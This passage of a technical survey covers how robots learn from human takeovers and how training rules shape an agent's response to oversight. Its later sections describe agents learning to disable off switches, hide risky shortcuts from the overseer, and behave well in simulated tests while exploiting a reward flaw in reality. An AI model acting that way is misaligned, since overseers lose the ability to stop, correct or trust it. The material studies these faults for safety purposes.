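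The alerts were useful far more often than the packing arm's 1 in 100, largely because a robot gets stuck several times in ten minutes, stays stuck for a while, and can call after the problem has begun. A rule that values calls by their past usefulness could also go wrong when the danger is physical. If the packing arm's overseer had usually reacted too late to save a colleague from a certain movement, past calls about that movement would look useless. The system should then call earlier or stop the arm automatically, but the rule could teach it to call less often, which would make things worse.

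### Automating the takeover

Some of the newest systems automate much of the takeover as well as the call. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, target the time that a human spends helping a robot out of unproductive behaviour. Their system estimates the value $V_t$ of the robot's situation, which should rise as the task progresses. It compares each recent change $\Delta V$ with an expected rate of progress $\epsilon$ and adds up the shortfalls:

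$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\bigr]$$

The factor $\gamma_r$ gives older changes less weight, and $1 - V_t$ reduces the score when the task is nearly complete. A brief drop in value, such as when the robot loosens its grip to try again, therefore does not necessarily trigger a takeover. A network learns to predict this score, and if the prediction is high enough, the system searches its memory of past interventions for a similar situation. A second policy then steers the robot towards a good state that followed in that case.

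With *UniIntervene*, the human controlled 14.6% of the training steps on five tasks with a real arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The figure was 34.3% with HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the whole training and corrects the robot. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper reports as an 8.6% improvement, calculated relative to the 81%. With 20 test attempts per task, that is seven more successes in 100, which could be chance. The reduction in human control is more convincing. But the trigger measures lack of progress, so a robot that was completing its task quickly while heading for someone's hand would not set it off. *UniIntervene* still relies on a human for rare and unsafe failures.

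Its recovery policy does not change while the robot learns. *UniIntervene++* adds a scheduler that keeps learning and chooses between three ways of continuing. The robot's own policy can act, a controller can guide the arm back to a recorded successful movement, or a program can combine ready-made movements based on the estimated positions of the objects. Each choice runs for a limited number of steps $k$, after which the scheduler chooses again. It learns from the reward

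$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} - c_{\text{call}} - c_{\text{dur}}\,\min\!\left(\frac{k}{K},\,1\right)$$

where $c_{\text{call}}$ is a charge for using either form of assistance and is zero if the robot's own policy acts. The last term discourages long runs, with $K$ setting the scale. Returning control is therefore part of the same decision as taking it. The policy gets control back when the scheduler expects this to bring the highest return, whether or not the policy acts like a human.

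A scheduler could still keep choosing the reliable assistants and never detect that the policy had improved. The system therefore reserves regular periods in which the policy must act alone. These periods become longer if the policy makes enough progress without straying too far from the recorded path, and shorter if it strays too far or a human has to stop it. In the ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

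Across five real tasks, robots trained with *UniIntervene++* succeeded in 89.7% of attempts, and the human controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. HIL-SERL achieved 83.7% with 54% human control, and UniIntervene achieved the same success rate with 18.8%. But the *UniIntervene++* robots still depended heavily on help, since humans and automatic assistants together controlled about 56% of the steps. Most of the human work had moved to the assistants, which people had to build first. When the researchers removed the program of ready-made movements, success fell to zero in the two tasks they tested.

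The 0.77% also leaves out the time a human spends watching. Human takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states and someone had to notice in time. Noticing is harder during the periods without assistance, when the system deliberately withholds its automatic help to test the policy. A failed trial with a ring wastes only a few seconds, but someone overseeing the packing arm would have to be ready to intervene throughout every unassisted period.

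## What the agent learns from an intervention

When an overseer takes over, the system can record the state, the action the agent proposed and the action the human took instead, but not the human's reason. To train the agent on this record, an engineer has to interpret it. The agent's action may have been bad, the human's action may have been good, or the situation may already have been going wrong. The engineer can also assume that every action the human allowed was acceptable. Each interpretation produces different training data.

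### One episode read in four ways

Suppose the packing arm carries a part towards the box in five steps of one second each. It acts by itself for the first three steps. At step 4 it proposes to continue its swing ($a_4$), which would hit a colleague's wrist. The overseer takes over and lifts the arm ($h_4$), then puts the part in the box at step 5 ($h_5$).

| Step | Action carried out | The agent's action was bad | The human's action was good | The state was going wrong | What the human let pass was acceptable |
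|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$ | nothing | nothing | 0 | $a_1$ is good enough |
| 2 | $a_2$ | nothing | nothing | 0 | $a_2$ is good enough |
| 3 | $a_3$ | nothing | nothing | −1 | $a_3$ is good enough |
| 4 | $h_4$ instead of $a_4$ | −1 for $a_4$ | copy $h_4$ | 0 | nothing |
| 5 | $h_5$ | nothing | copy $h_5$ | 0 | nothing |

The labels for step 3 contradict each other. The −1 is right if the arm was already moving too fast at step 3. But if the colleague's hand only appeared at step 4, the −1 trains the agent to avoid a harmless movement.

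The blocking scheme of 2017 penalised the agent's action. If a Q-learning agent treats the blocked step as its own, its estimate for $a_4$ moves towards

$$r^* + \gamma \max_b Q(s_5, b)$$

where $r^*$ is the penalty and $s_5$ is the state that the human's action led to. The agent learns that $a_4$ is bad, but not that lifting the arm would have been better. The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the value of the safe state into which the human steered the arm.

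### Learning from the steps without an intervention

Most of the time, an overseer decides not to intervene. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses these decisions as well as the interventions. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the agent is doing well enough whenever the human leaves it in control. It also assumes that a takeover means the current state is bad, and that the human's actions then show a nearly optimal way back to a good state.

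The method turns these assumptions into constraints on the agent's action values. If $B$ is the lowest value that counts as good enough, the packing episode gives

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s_t,a_t) &\ge B && \text{for } t = 1,2,3\\ Q(s_4,a_4) &< B\\ Q(s_t,h_t) &\ge Q(s_t,b) && \text{for } t = 4,5 \text{ and every action } b\end{aligned}$$

One way to train on such constraints is to add up the amounts by which the current estimates violate them:

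$$\sum_{t=1}^{3}\max\bigl(0,\,B-Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\,Q(s_4,a_4)-B\bigr) + \sum_{t=4}^{5}\Bigl(\max_b Q(s_t,b)-Q(s_t,h_t)\Bigr)$$

The agent does not have to find the best action at steps 1 to 3, because any value of at least $B$ satisfies the constraint. This saves human effort, since an agent that had to be optimal everywhere would need the expert's advice everywhere. In a driving task in simulation and on a real robot, the agent learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of human control.

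That minute does not include the time the human spent watching, which the method depends on. If the overseer looks away while the packing arm passes close to someone's hand, the system treats the movement as good enough and records it as a positive example.

### Driving without a reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a driving agent without any reward from the environment. In their method, HACO, a human watches a simulated car and takes over with the steering wheel or pedals. The agent learns a substitute for the usual action value by minimising

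$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - Q(s,\tilde a)\bigr)^2 + I\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - Q(s,h)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$$y = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\bigl[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the action the car carried out, and $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The term with $I$ lowers the value of the agent's action and raises the value of the human's. The squared term spreads these values back to earlier steps, as Q-learning does with rewards. The logarithm adds a bonus for keeping several actions probable, so that the agent explores what the human permits.

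An agent trained on this value alone can learn to provoke takeovers, because good driving follows them. It might steer off the road near the edge, for example, and leave the human to drive. Li and colleagues therefore charge it a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$C(s,a) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot h}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

This cost depends on the angle between the two actions. Suppose the first number in an action is steering and the second is acceleration. If the agent chooses (0.2, 0.8) and the human steers the other way and brakes with (−0.6, −0.8), the cost is 1.92 out of a possible 2. A second value function, $Q_{\text{int}}$, estimates the discounted sum of future costs, and the policy maximises

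$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) - Q_{\text{int}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

A constant cost of 1 per takeover gave worse results. Li and colleagues attribute this to the human's reaction time. The agent may already be correcting its mistake when the human takes the wheel, and a constant cost would punish the correction. The angle-based cost is close to zero if the agent and the human are now doing the same thing, but it doesn't account for how strongly they do it. If the agent accelerates at full power, (0, 1), and the human reduces this to (0, 0.1), the cost is zero, even though the difference could determine whether the car hits someone.

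### Penalising the step before a takeover

A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has made a useful correction but a poor demonstration of driving. The car should learn to avoid the situation, and copying the driver would teach it to brake hard at the last moment. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from this example. Their method ignores the task's own reward and uses only the timing of the takeovers:

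$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a takeover begins at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the packing episode, step 3 gets the −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that kept repeating the same movement would learn to value step 3 at −1, step 2 at −0.9 and step 1 at −0.81, so it would have a reason to change course earlier. The human's steps also go into the training data, but the agent does not have to copy them.

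Luo and colleagues tested how much the quality of the corrections matters by simulating experts of different skill. In one version, the expert usually stepped in when a separate value function rated the agent's action clearly below the expert's, and in another it stepped in at random. They compared both versions with HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

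| Task and the expert's own score | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic hand turning a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper, about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

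An agent can evidently learn to walk well from an expert who walks badly. But the value function used to time the interventions could be much better than the expert's policy, so the agent learned things from the timing that it could not learn from the corrections alone. When Luo and colleagues made this value function less accurate, the trained agents performed worse.

Their theory has the same structure. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the expert's corrections and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy the expert uses as a standard when deciding whether to step in. Under their assumptions, the shortfall of the trained policy is at most

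$$\min\bigl(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\bigr) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ is how much worse than the expert's an action must be before the expert is likely to step in, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy differs from the two reference policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$. If the best policy scores 100, the expert's standard is worth 95 and the corrections are worth 20, the first part of the limit is 5 for RLIF and 80 for DAgger.

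The method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance on a real robot arm, with a human intervening. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, it succeeded in every test attempt. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

RLIF would nevertheless learn poorly from the packing arm's overseer, who intervenes only to prevent danger and tolerates clumsiness. An arm that never moved would never cause a takeover, so it would receive the best possible return. Without a task reward, RLIF works only if the human also intervenes when the robot achieves nothing.

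### HIL-SERL: corrections as experience

HIL-SERL keeps the reward for the task and gives the takeover itself no label. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it trains a real robot:

1. The operator moves the robot by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on them then provides the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
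2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These steps go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The robot's own steps go into a second replay buffer. The operator's corrections go into both.
5. The learning algorithm, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from each buffer.

Putting corrections in both buffers makes the algorithm use them more often. If the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps, including the corrections, and the other holds 30,000, the algorithm draws each correction $1 + 30{,}000/4{,}000 = 8.5$ times as often as a step the robot took by itself.

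The critic, the network that estimates action values, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,\bar Q(s',a')\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. The policy maximises the critic's estimate plus a bonus for randomness. No term rewards the policy for resembling the human. A correction shows the critic what happened after the human's action, and if the critic later rates another action higher, the policy chooses that one.

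In the packing episode, HIL-SERL stores the steps with $h_4$ and $h_5$ but not the proposal $a_4$, because the arm never carried it out. The agent gets no direct evidence that $a_4$ was dangerous, so it may propose the same swing again until it rates other actions higher. This is acceptable when the mistake only makes the robot miss a slot. The robots also had a low-level controller that limited the effect of random actions during contact.

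The researchers trained one- and two-armed robots on tasks such as computer assembly, furniture assembly and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. For most tasks, they compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice episodes and about as many interventions. For Jenga and object flipping, where corrections during the movement were impractical, they compared it with imitation of 50 and 200 demonstrations. The table shows some of the results.

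| Task | Training, in hours | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
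| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Imitation succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average. The gain in speed comes from discounting, which gives quicker success a higher return, whereas an imitator copies the human's pace.

Each 100% in the table comes from 100 attempts. This is impressive for assembly, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. HIL-SERL did less well on other researchers' tasks, such as those used to test UniIntervene and UniIntervene++.

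Luo and colleagues also tested the method with 200 demonstrations instead of corrections. The success rate fell to 48% for the memory module and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object. Corrections therefore mattered most when the robot had to keep reacting to contact, and made little difference for a quick movement that it could repeat until it worked.

With HIL-SERL, takeovers became shorter and the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently. The decline with HIL-SERL was partly deliberate, since the operators gradually intervened less as the robot improved. They also avoided long takeovers that completed the task, because these made the critic overestimate the value of earlier states and destabilised training.

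### Corrections for large robot models

This method is difficult to apply to a vision-language-action model, because many standard algorithms need the probability of each action, which models that generate whole movements do not readily provide. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with RECAP, a method developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. RECAP improves a model that has already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

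The robot attempts the task, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert may take over to correct mistakes. A separate network then learns to predict from a camera image how many steps remain until success. Its prediction, with a minus sign, is the value $V$. With each step costing 1, the *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the network had predicted:

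$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

If the network predicts 50 more steps and then predicts 35 ten steps later, the advantage is $-10 - 35 + 50 = 5$. If the second prediction is 48 instead, the advantage is $-8$.

RECAP converts the advantage into a marker for whether the action was an improvement, and the model trains on all the data with this marker as an extra input. The model therefore learns from poor actions as well, but as examples of what to do when the marker is negative. With $\pi_0$ for the behaviour in the data and $I$ for the positive marker, the improved policy is

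$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s, I)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the robot grasped a shirt from the left in 20% of the recorded attempts, but in 60% of those marked as improvements. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy grasps from the left 60% of the time, and getting this policy only requires running the model with the positive marker. With $\beta = 2$, it does so 90% of the time.

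Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. RECAP trains on demonstrations, independent practice and corrections together, so these results do not show how much the corrections contributed.

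A cheaper approach leaves the large model unchanged. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, train a small network to adjust the model's actions, and store corrections in both buffers as HIL-SERL does. They report an average success rate above 95% after 1.5 hours of training on a real arm. The human's input is also an adjustment here:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{model}} + \lambda\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ comes from the human or the small network, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A small $\lambda$ keeps learning stable but weakens the human's control. If $\lambda$ were 0.3 and the model pushed forward at full speed, a human pulling back at full strength would still leave the arm moving forward at 70% of its speed. For such cases, the system has a separate emergency signal that ends the attempt and resets the robot.

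### When the timing is unreliable

Penalising the step before a takeover only makes sense if the human takes over soon after the mistake. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, tested this by showing two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asking when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames between viewings, at 30 frames a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. The packing arm makes ten decisions a second, so a shift of 20 frames would put the penalty about seven decisions away from the right one.

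GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. Its real robots also pay 0.05 for every other step, so standing still is no longer free. Because similar actions can lead to a takeover on one occasion and not on another, the critic predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average. It represents this range by quantiles $z_\tau$, so that 30% of returns, for instance, are no higher than $z_{0.3}$. To choose an action, the agent samples several from its policy and takes the one with the best results in the lower part of the range:

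$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \sim \pi}\ \sum_{\tau \le 0.7} z_\tau(s_t,a)$$

Suppose one action returns 10 in seven cases out of ten and −1 in the other three, while another always returns 6. The first has the higher average, 6.7. But its average over the worst seven of the ten cases is 5.3, so GAINS chooses the second.

In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% better than RLIF and 67% better than HIL-SERL. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations during training rose by an average of 28. On two real tasks, GAINS exceeded 90% success within an hour.

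The simulated comparison has a weakness because humans decided only when to intervene. Trained policies supplied the corrections, and in the two hardest tasks the researchers had trained those policies with GAINS itself. The method also doesn't identify which action caused a takeover. It makes the agent less likely to take actions with mixed results, whether those results come from late interventions or from real risk.

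### A bonus for the human's actions

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. The paper found that real corrections were often far from optimal, so its method gives each human-controlled step a bonus $b$ but does not require the agent to copy the human's action closely.

With an ordinary critic, the bonus would spread backwards and reward the mistakes that caused the takeover. In the packing episode, with $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it would add 0.95 to the value of step 4 and 0.86 to that of step 3, where the arm was still swinging towards the wrist. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic $Q_{\text{task}}$ uses only the real reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, adds the bonus but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

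$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \approx r + b\,I + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Steps 4 and 5 now gain 0.5 each, and the first three gain nothing. In tests with a single critic, larger bonuses lowered the success rate, and in a small grid world the agent got stuck before reaching its goal.

The policy maximises $Q_{\text{opt}}$ plus a small term for imitating the human's corrections, $\lambda \log \pi(h \mid s)$, with $\lambda$ around 0.1. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the imitation term has no lasting effect, because corrections make up a shrinking share of the data as the agent improves. In a short training run, the share may still be large. When they trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the human controlled 18% of the steps.

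After that training, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while reinforcement learning with imitation but no bonus succeeded in none. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three, a difference that could be due to chance. In three single-arm tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the comparison methods.

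### Whether the agent should copy the human

Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning makes better use of human interventions than imitation does. In the HIL-SERL experiments, reinforcement learning doubled the success rate of imitation with similar human input. But when Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated robots, HIL-SERL's method and RLIF both failed to learn within the available steps, while HG-DAgger, an imitation method, made some progress.

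Training time probably explains much of this disagreement. The simulated runs lasted 8,000 or 12,000 steps, about 13 or 20 minutes at ten steps a second, whereas HIL-SERL trained for at least an hour per task, including resets and pauses. An imitator learns something from the first correction, but reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end of an episode needs enough successes to identify which actions led to them.

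How well imitation works also depends on the quality of the corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that imitation was competitive when the simulated expert was perfect but fell behind Q-OIL as the expert got worse. On the two easier simulated tasks in *GAINS*, where the corrections were reliable, an algorithm that favours recorded actions with a high advantage succeeded about as often as GAINS. Even in the RLIF experiments, HG-DAgger scored slightly higher than RLIF on the two-legged walker (113 against 109) when a strong expert intervened at random. Imitation is therefore most useful early in training or with a skilled human. A weak imitation term alongside the reward can speed up learning without limiting the agent to the human's ability.

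These experiments measure success at a task, where a poor correction mostly wastes time. Corrections that prevent injuries raise another difficulty, because the human may react to something the agent cannot observe. Suppose the overseer stops the packing arm because someone's hand is behind the box, out of the camera's view. An arm trained to copy the correction learns to stop during some ordinary reaches, and an arm that receives a penalty learns that those reaches are bad. Neither can learn to stop only when the hand is there unless the engineer adds a sensor that detects it.

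## How interventions distort what is learned

An overseer who saves the agent from harm also changes the rewards from which it learns. Suppose a walking robot can take a safe path worth 8 or a shortcut worth 10. Without help, the shortcut ends in a fall with probability 0.3, and a fall costs 100, so its value is

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 100 = -23$$

If the overseer catches the robot every time and lets it finish, every trip along the shortcut earns 10. The agent learns that the shortcut is better than the safe path by 2, although it is worse by 31 once the overseer leaves.

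A penalty of $c$ for each rescue lowers the shortcut's apparent value to $10 - 0.3c$, which is below 8 if $c$ is greater than about 6.7. A penalty of 7 therefore changes the agent's choice, but it would be too small if the robot fell only one time in ten. The shortcut would then appear to be worth 9.3, although its value without help is −1. A penalty of 110 would give the right value for any probability of falling, because a fall gives a reward of −100 and also forfeits the 10. But to choose that penalty, the engineer has to assign a numerical value to the fall, and there is no agreed way to do this for a catastrophe.

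A large penalty for being rescued can teach the agent to avoid being stopped, rather than to rely on rescue. The agent can avoid the penalty by walking safely or by taking the shortcut where the overseer can't see it. If it has never fallen without help, it still values the hidden shortcut at 10.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for agents that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They describe an interruption as another policy that temporarily replaces the agent's own. A rule determines when the situation calls for an interruption, which then takes place with probability $\theta_t$.

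An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions during training, its own policy approaches the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\bigr] = 0$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi_t}$ is the value of the agent's current policy, both calculated assuming no further interruptions. The agent may visit states it reaches only because someone interrupted it, but the prospect of another interruption must not affect what it eventually learns to do.

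Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property, under conditions on exploration, while Sarsa needs a small change. Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, is an on-policy relative of Q-learning. It updates its estimate with the value of the next action $a'$ that the agent carries out:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\bigr)$$

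Q-learning instead uses the best available next action, regardless of what actually follows. Suppose the packing arm has a short route to the box worth 10 and a long one worth 8, with no discounting. On the short route, the overseer stops the arm half the time as a precaution and sends it back with no reward. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and values the short route at 5. Q-learning values it at 10, because continuing is still the best action where the overseer may step in.

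If the arm could also push the stop button out of the overseer's reach, at a penalty of 1, it could then take the short route without interruption. Sarsa would value this at 9 and prefer it to both routes. Q-learning would also value it at 9, but would not prefer it because it already values the short route at 10. However, because Q-learning ignores interruptions, the arm keeps choosing a route that earns only 5 on average. The modified version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, also ignores interruptions. It updates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer then makes the arm do something else.

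### Why the proof needs gaps in the oversight

As in the classical proof for Q-learning, the agent must keep trying every action, so interruptions can become nearly certain over time, but not too quickly. Suppose that on the $n$-th visit to a state, the overseer leaves the agent alone with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the agent independently explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agent then explores without interruption with probability $1/n$. Because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, these uninterrupted exploratory moves never stop, although there are only about 14 on average in the first million visits. If the overseer instead left the agent alone with probability $1/n$, the expected total would stay below 3 however many visits there were.

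If the packing arm is making a dangerous swing, each of those 14 moves could injure someone. An overseer who will not accept even one catastrophe must therefore block the swing every time, but the proof requires that some attempts go uninterrupted. If a Q-learning arm is always blocked and receives no penalty, it may keep proposing the swing, as might an arm trained with HIL-SERL.

The proof also concerns interruptions that replace the agent's action. If the overseer catches the walking robot by hand, the robot's commands may go through unchanged while the hand changes their result. Q-learning treats the hand as part of the environment and learns that the shortcut is worth 10. If the overseer instead steers the robot back to safety by remote control, the log contains a recovery that the robot could perform itself. The value of 10 is then correct only once the robot has learned the recovery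 and no longer has to wait for help.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put interruptions into a more general framework, the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one function to the usual description of states, actions and rewards:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This function gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. Without any modification, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. A blocker sets it to zero for forbidden actions and raises the probabilities of the others so that they still add up to one. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe an overseer who tests the agent in a simulator before deciding whether to let it act. It also covers damage to a robot's motors, a modification that an agent should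 avoid.

The agent does not observe the modification when it chooses an action. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this explicit by redrawing the model so that each decision depends only on the state. Training can still adapt the policy to the overseer, because some policies earn more reward than others under the same oversight.

Langlois and Everitt separate two ways in which a policy can adapt. It can change its situation, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It can also change how it behaves under inspection, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger a constraint. They found that algorithms differ in which of these they encourage:

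- Q-learning encourages neither. It learns the best policy for a world without modifications. The same holds for *virtual Sarsa*, which draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy.
- *Empirical Sarsa*, which uses the next action that took place, encourages the agent to reach situations with less interference. It still chooses its present action as if nobody could change it.
- *Evolution strategies*, which try variations of a policy and favour those with more total reward, encourage both.

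Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores modifications, which contradicts researchers' earlier suspicion that whether a method ignores them depends on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. The proofs for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa still require the classical exploration conditions, but an $\epsilon$-greedy agent may no longer meet them, because an overseer can override every random action it attempts.

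### An agent that behaves well only in the test

In their main experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave the agent a choice between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task as intended earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. In 10% of episodes, the agent ended up in the setting it had not chosen. Whenever it was in the real setting, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

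They also used two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later actions random. The average rewards in the table follow from the rewards and probabilities above.

| Algorithm | Setting chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
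|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent would have earned 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by producing a policy that behaved well in the test and exploited the flaw outside it. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the behaviour shown. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they expose the flaw to the supervisor.

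The last two columns show that an algorithm that ignores interference leaves the off switch alone but also ignores the effects of the whisky. The engineer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. Q-learning ignores the replacement if the log contains the executed action. If the log contains the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the replacement as part of the environment and takes it into account. Recording the proposed action works only if the replacement depends on that action and the state, and not on how the policy behaves elsewhere.

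The environments were tiny, and the algorithms trained for millions of steps. The results show that the update rule can determine how an agent responds to oversight, but they do not show how a large network will behave when trained on a few hours of robot data.

### Which fault each training rule encourages

The methods in earlier sections differ in what they record and penalise, and so in the fault they are likely to produce.

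| Training rule | Relying on rescue | Avoiding being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the agent's proposal with the reward after the takeover | Encouraged | Encouraged only if takeovers lose reward |
| Penalise the blocked proposal, as in the 2017 scheme | Discouraged if the penalty is large enough | Encouraged, including through gaps in the blocker |
| Penalise the step before a takeover, as in RLIF | Discouraged | Strongly encouraged, since nothing else affects the reward |
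| Imitate the correction, as in HG-DAgger | No reward for it, but the agent may learn to repair mistakes and not to prevent them | Not encouraged |
| Store the executed action and estimate the future from the agent's own policy, as in HIL-SERL | Possible if the data lack the outcome without help | Little encouragement |

The entry for HIL-SERL follows from the theory of virtual Sarsa, whose update has the same form. But HIL-SERL's operators take over when the robot would otherwise fail, so the data often lack the failure. The critic must then estimate the result of the robot's own action from other examples, and the nearest one may be the human's successful correction.

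### When avoiding interventions is the right lesson

Most engineers who train robots would not call it a fault if the robot learned to avoid interventions. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the human intervened often at first, and the rate fell to zero as the robot learned the task. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a low intervention rate as one of its main results. Its method predicts how a human would correct each proposed movement and keeps the policy close to that prediction in directions where human corrections are consistent. On three real tasks, the intervention rates were 12%, 17% and 65%, compared with 23%, 62% and 85% for RLT, an earlier method.

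A falling intervention rate indicates improvement if the robot can lower it only by doing the task better. For example, an operator watching a robot plug in a charger steps in when the plug is crooked, and the robot cannot hide the plug. Testing the robot without the operator can confirm the improvement. Zhao and colleagues did this, and their robots succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts on the real-world tasks. On a fourth, simulated task, their method needed slightly more intervention than RLT but succeeded more often, so ranking the two methods by intervention rate alone would have given the wrong order.

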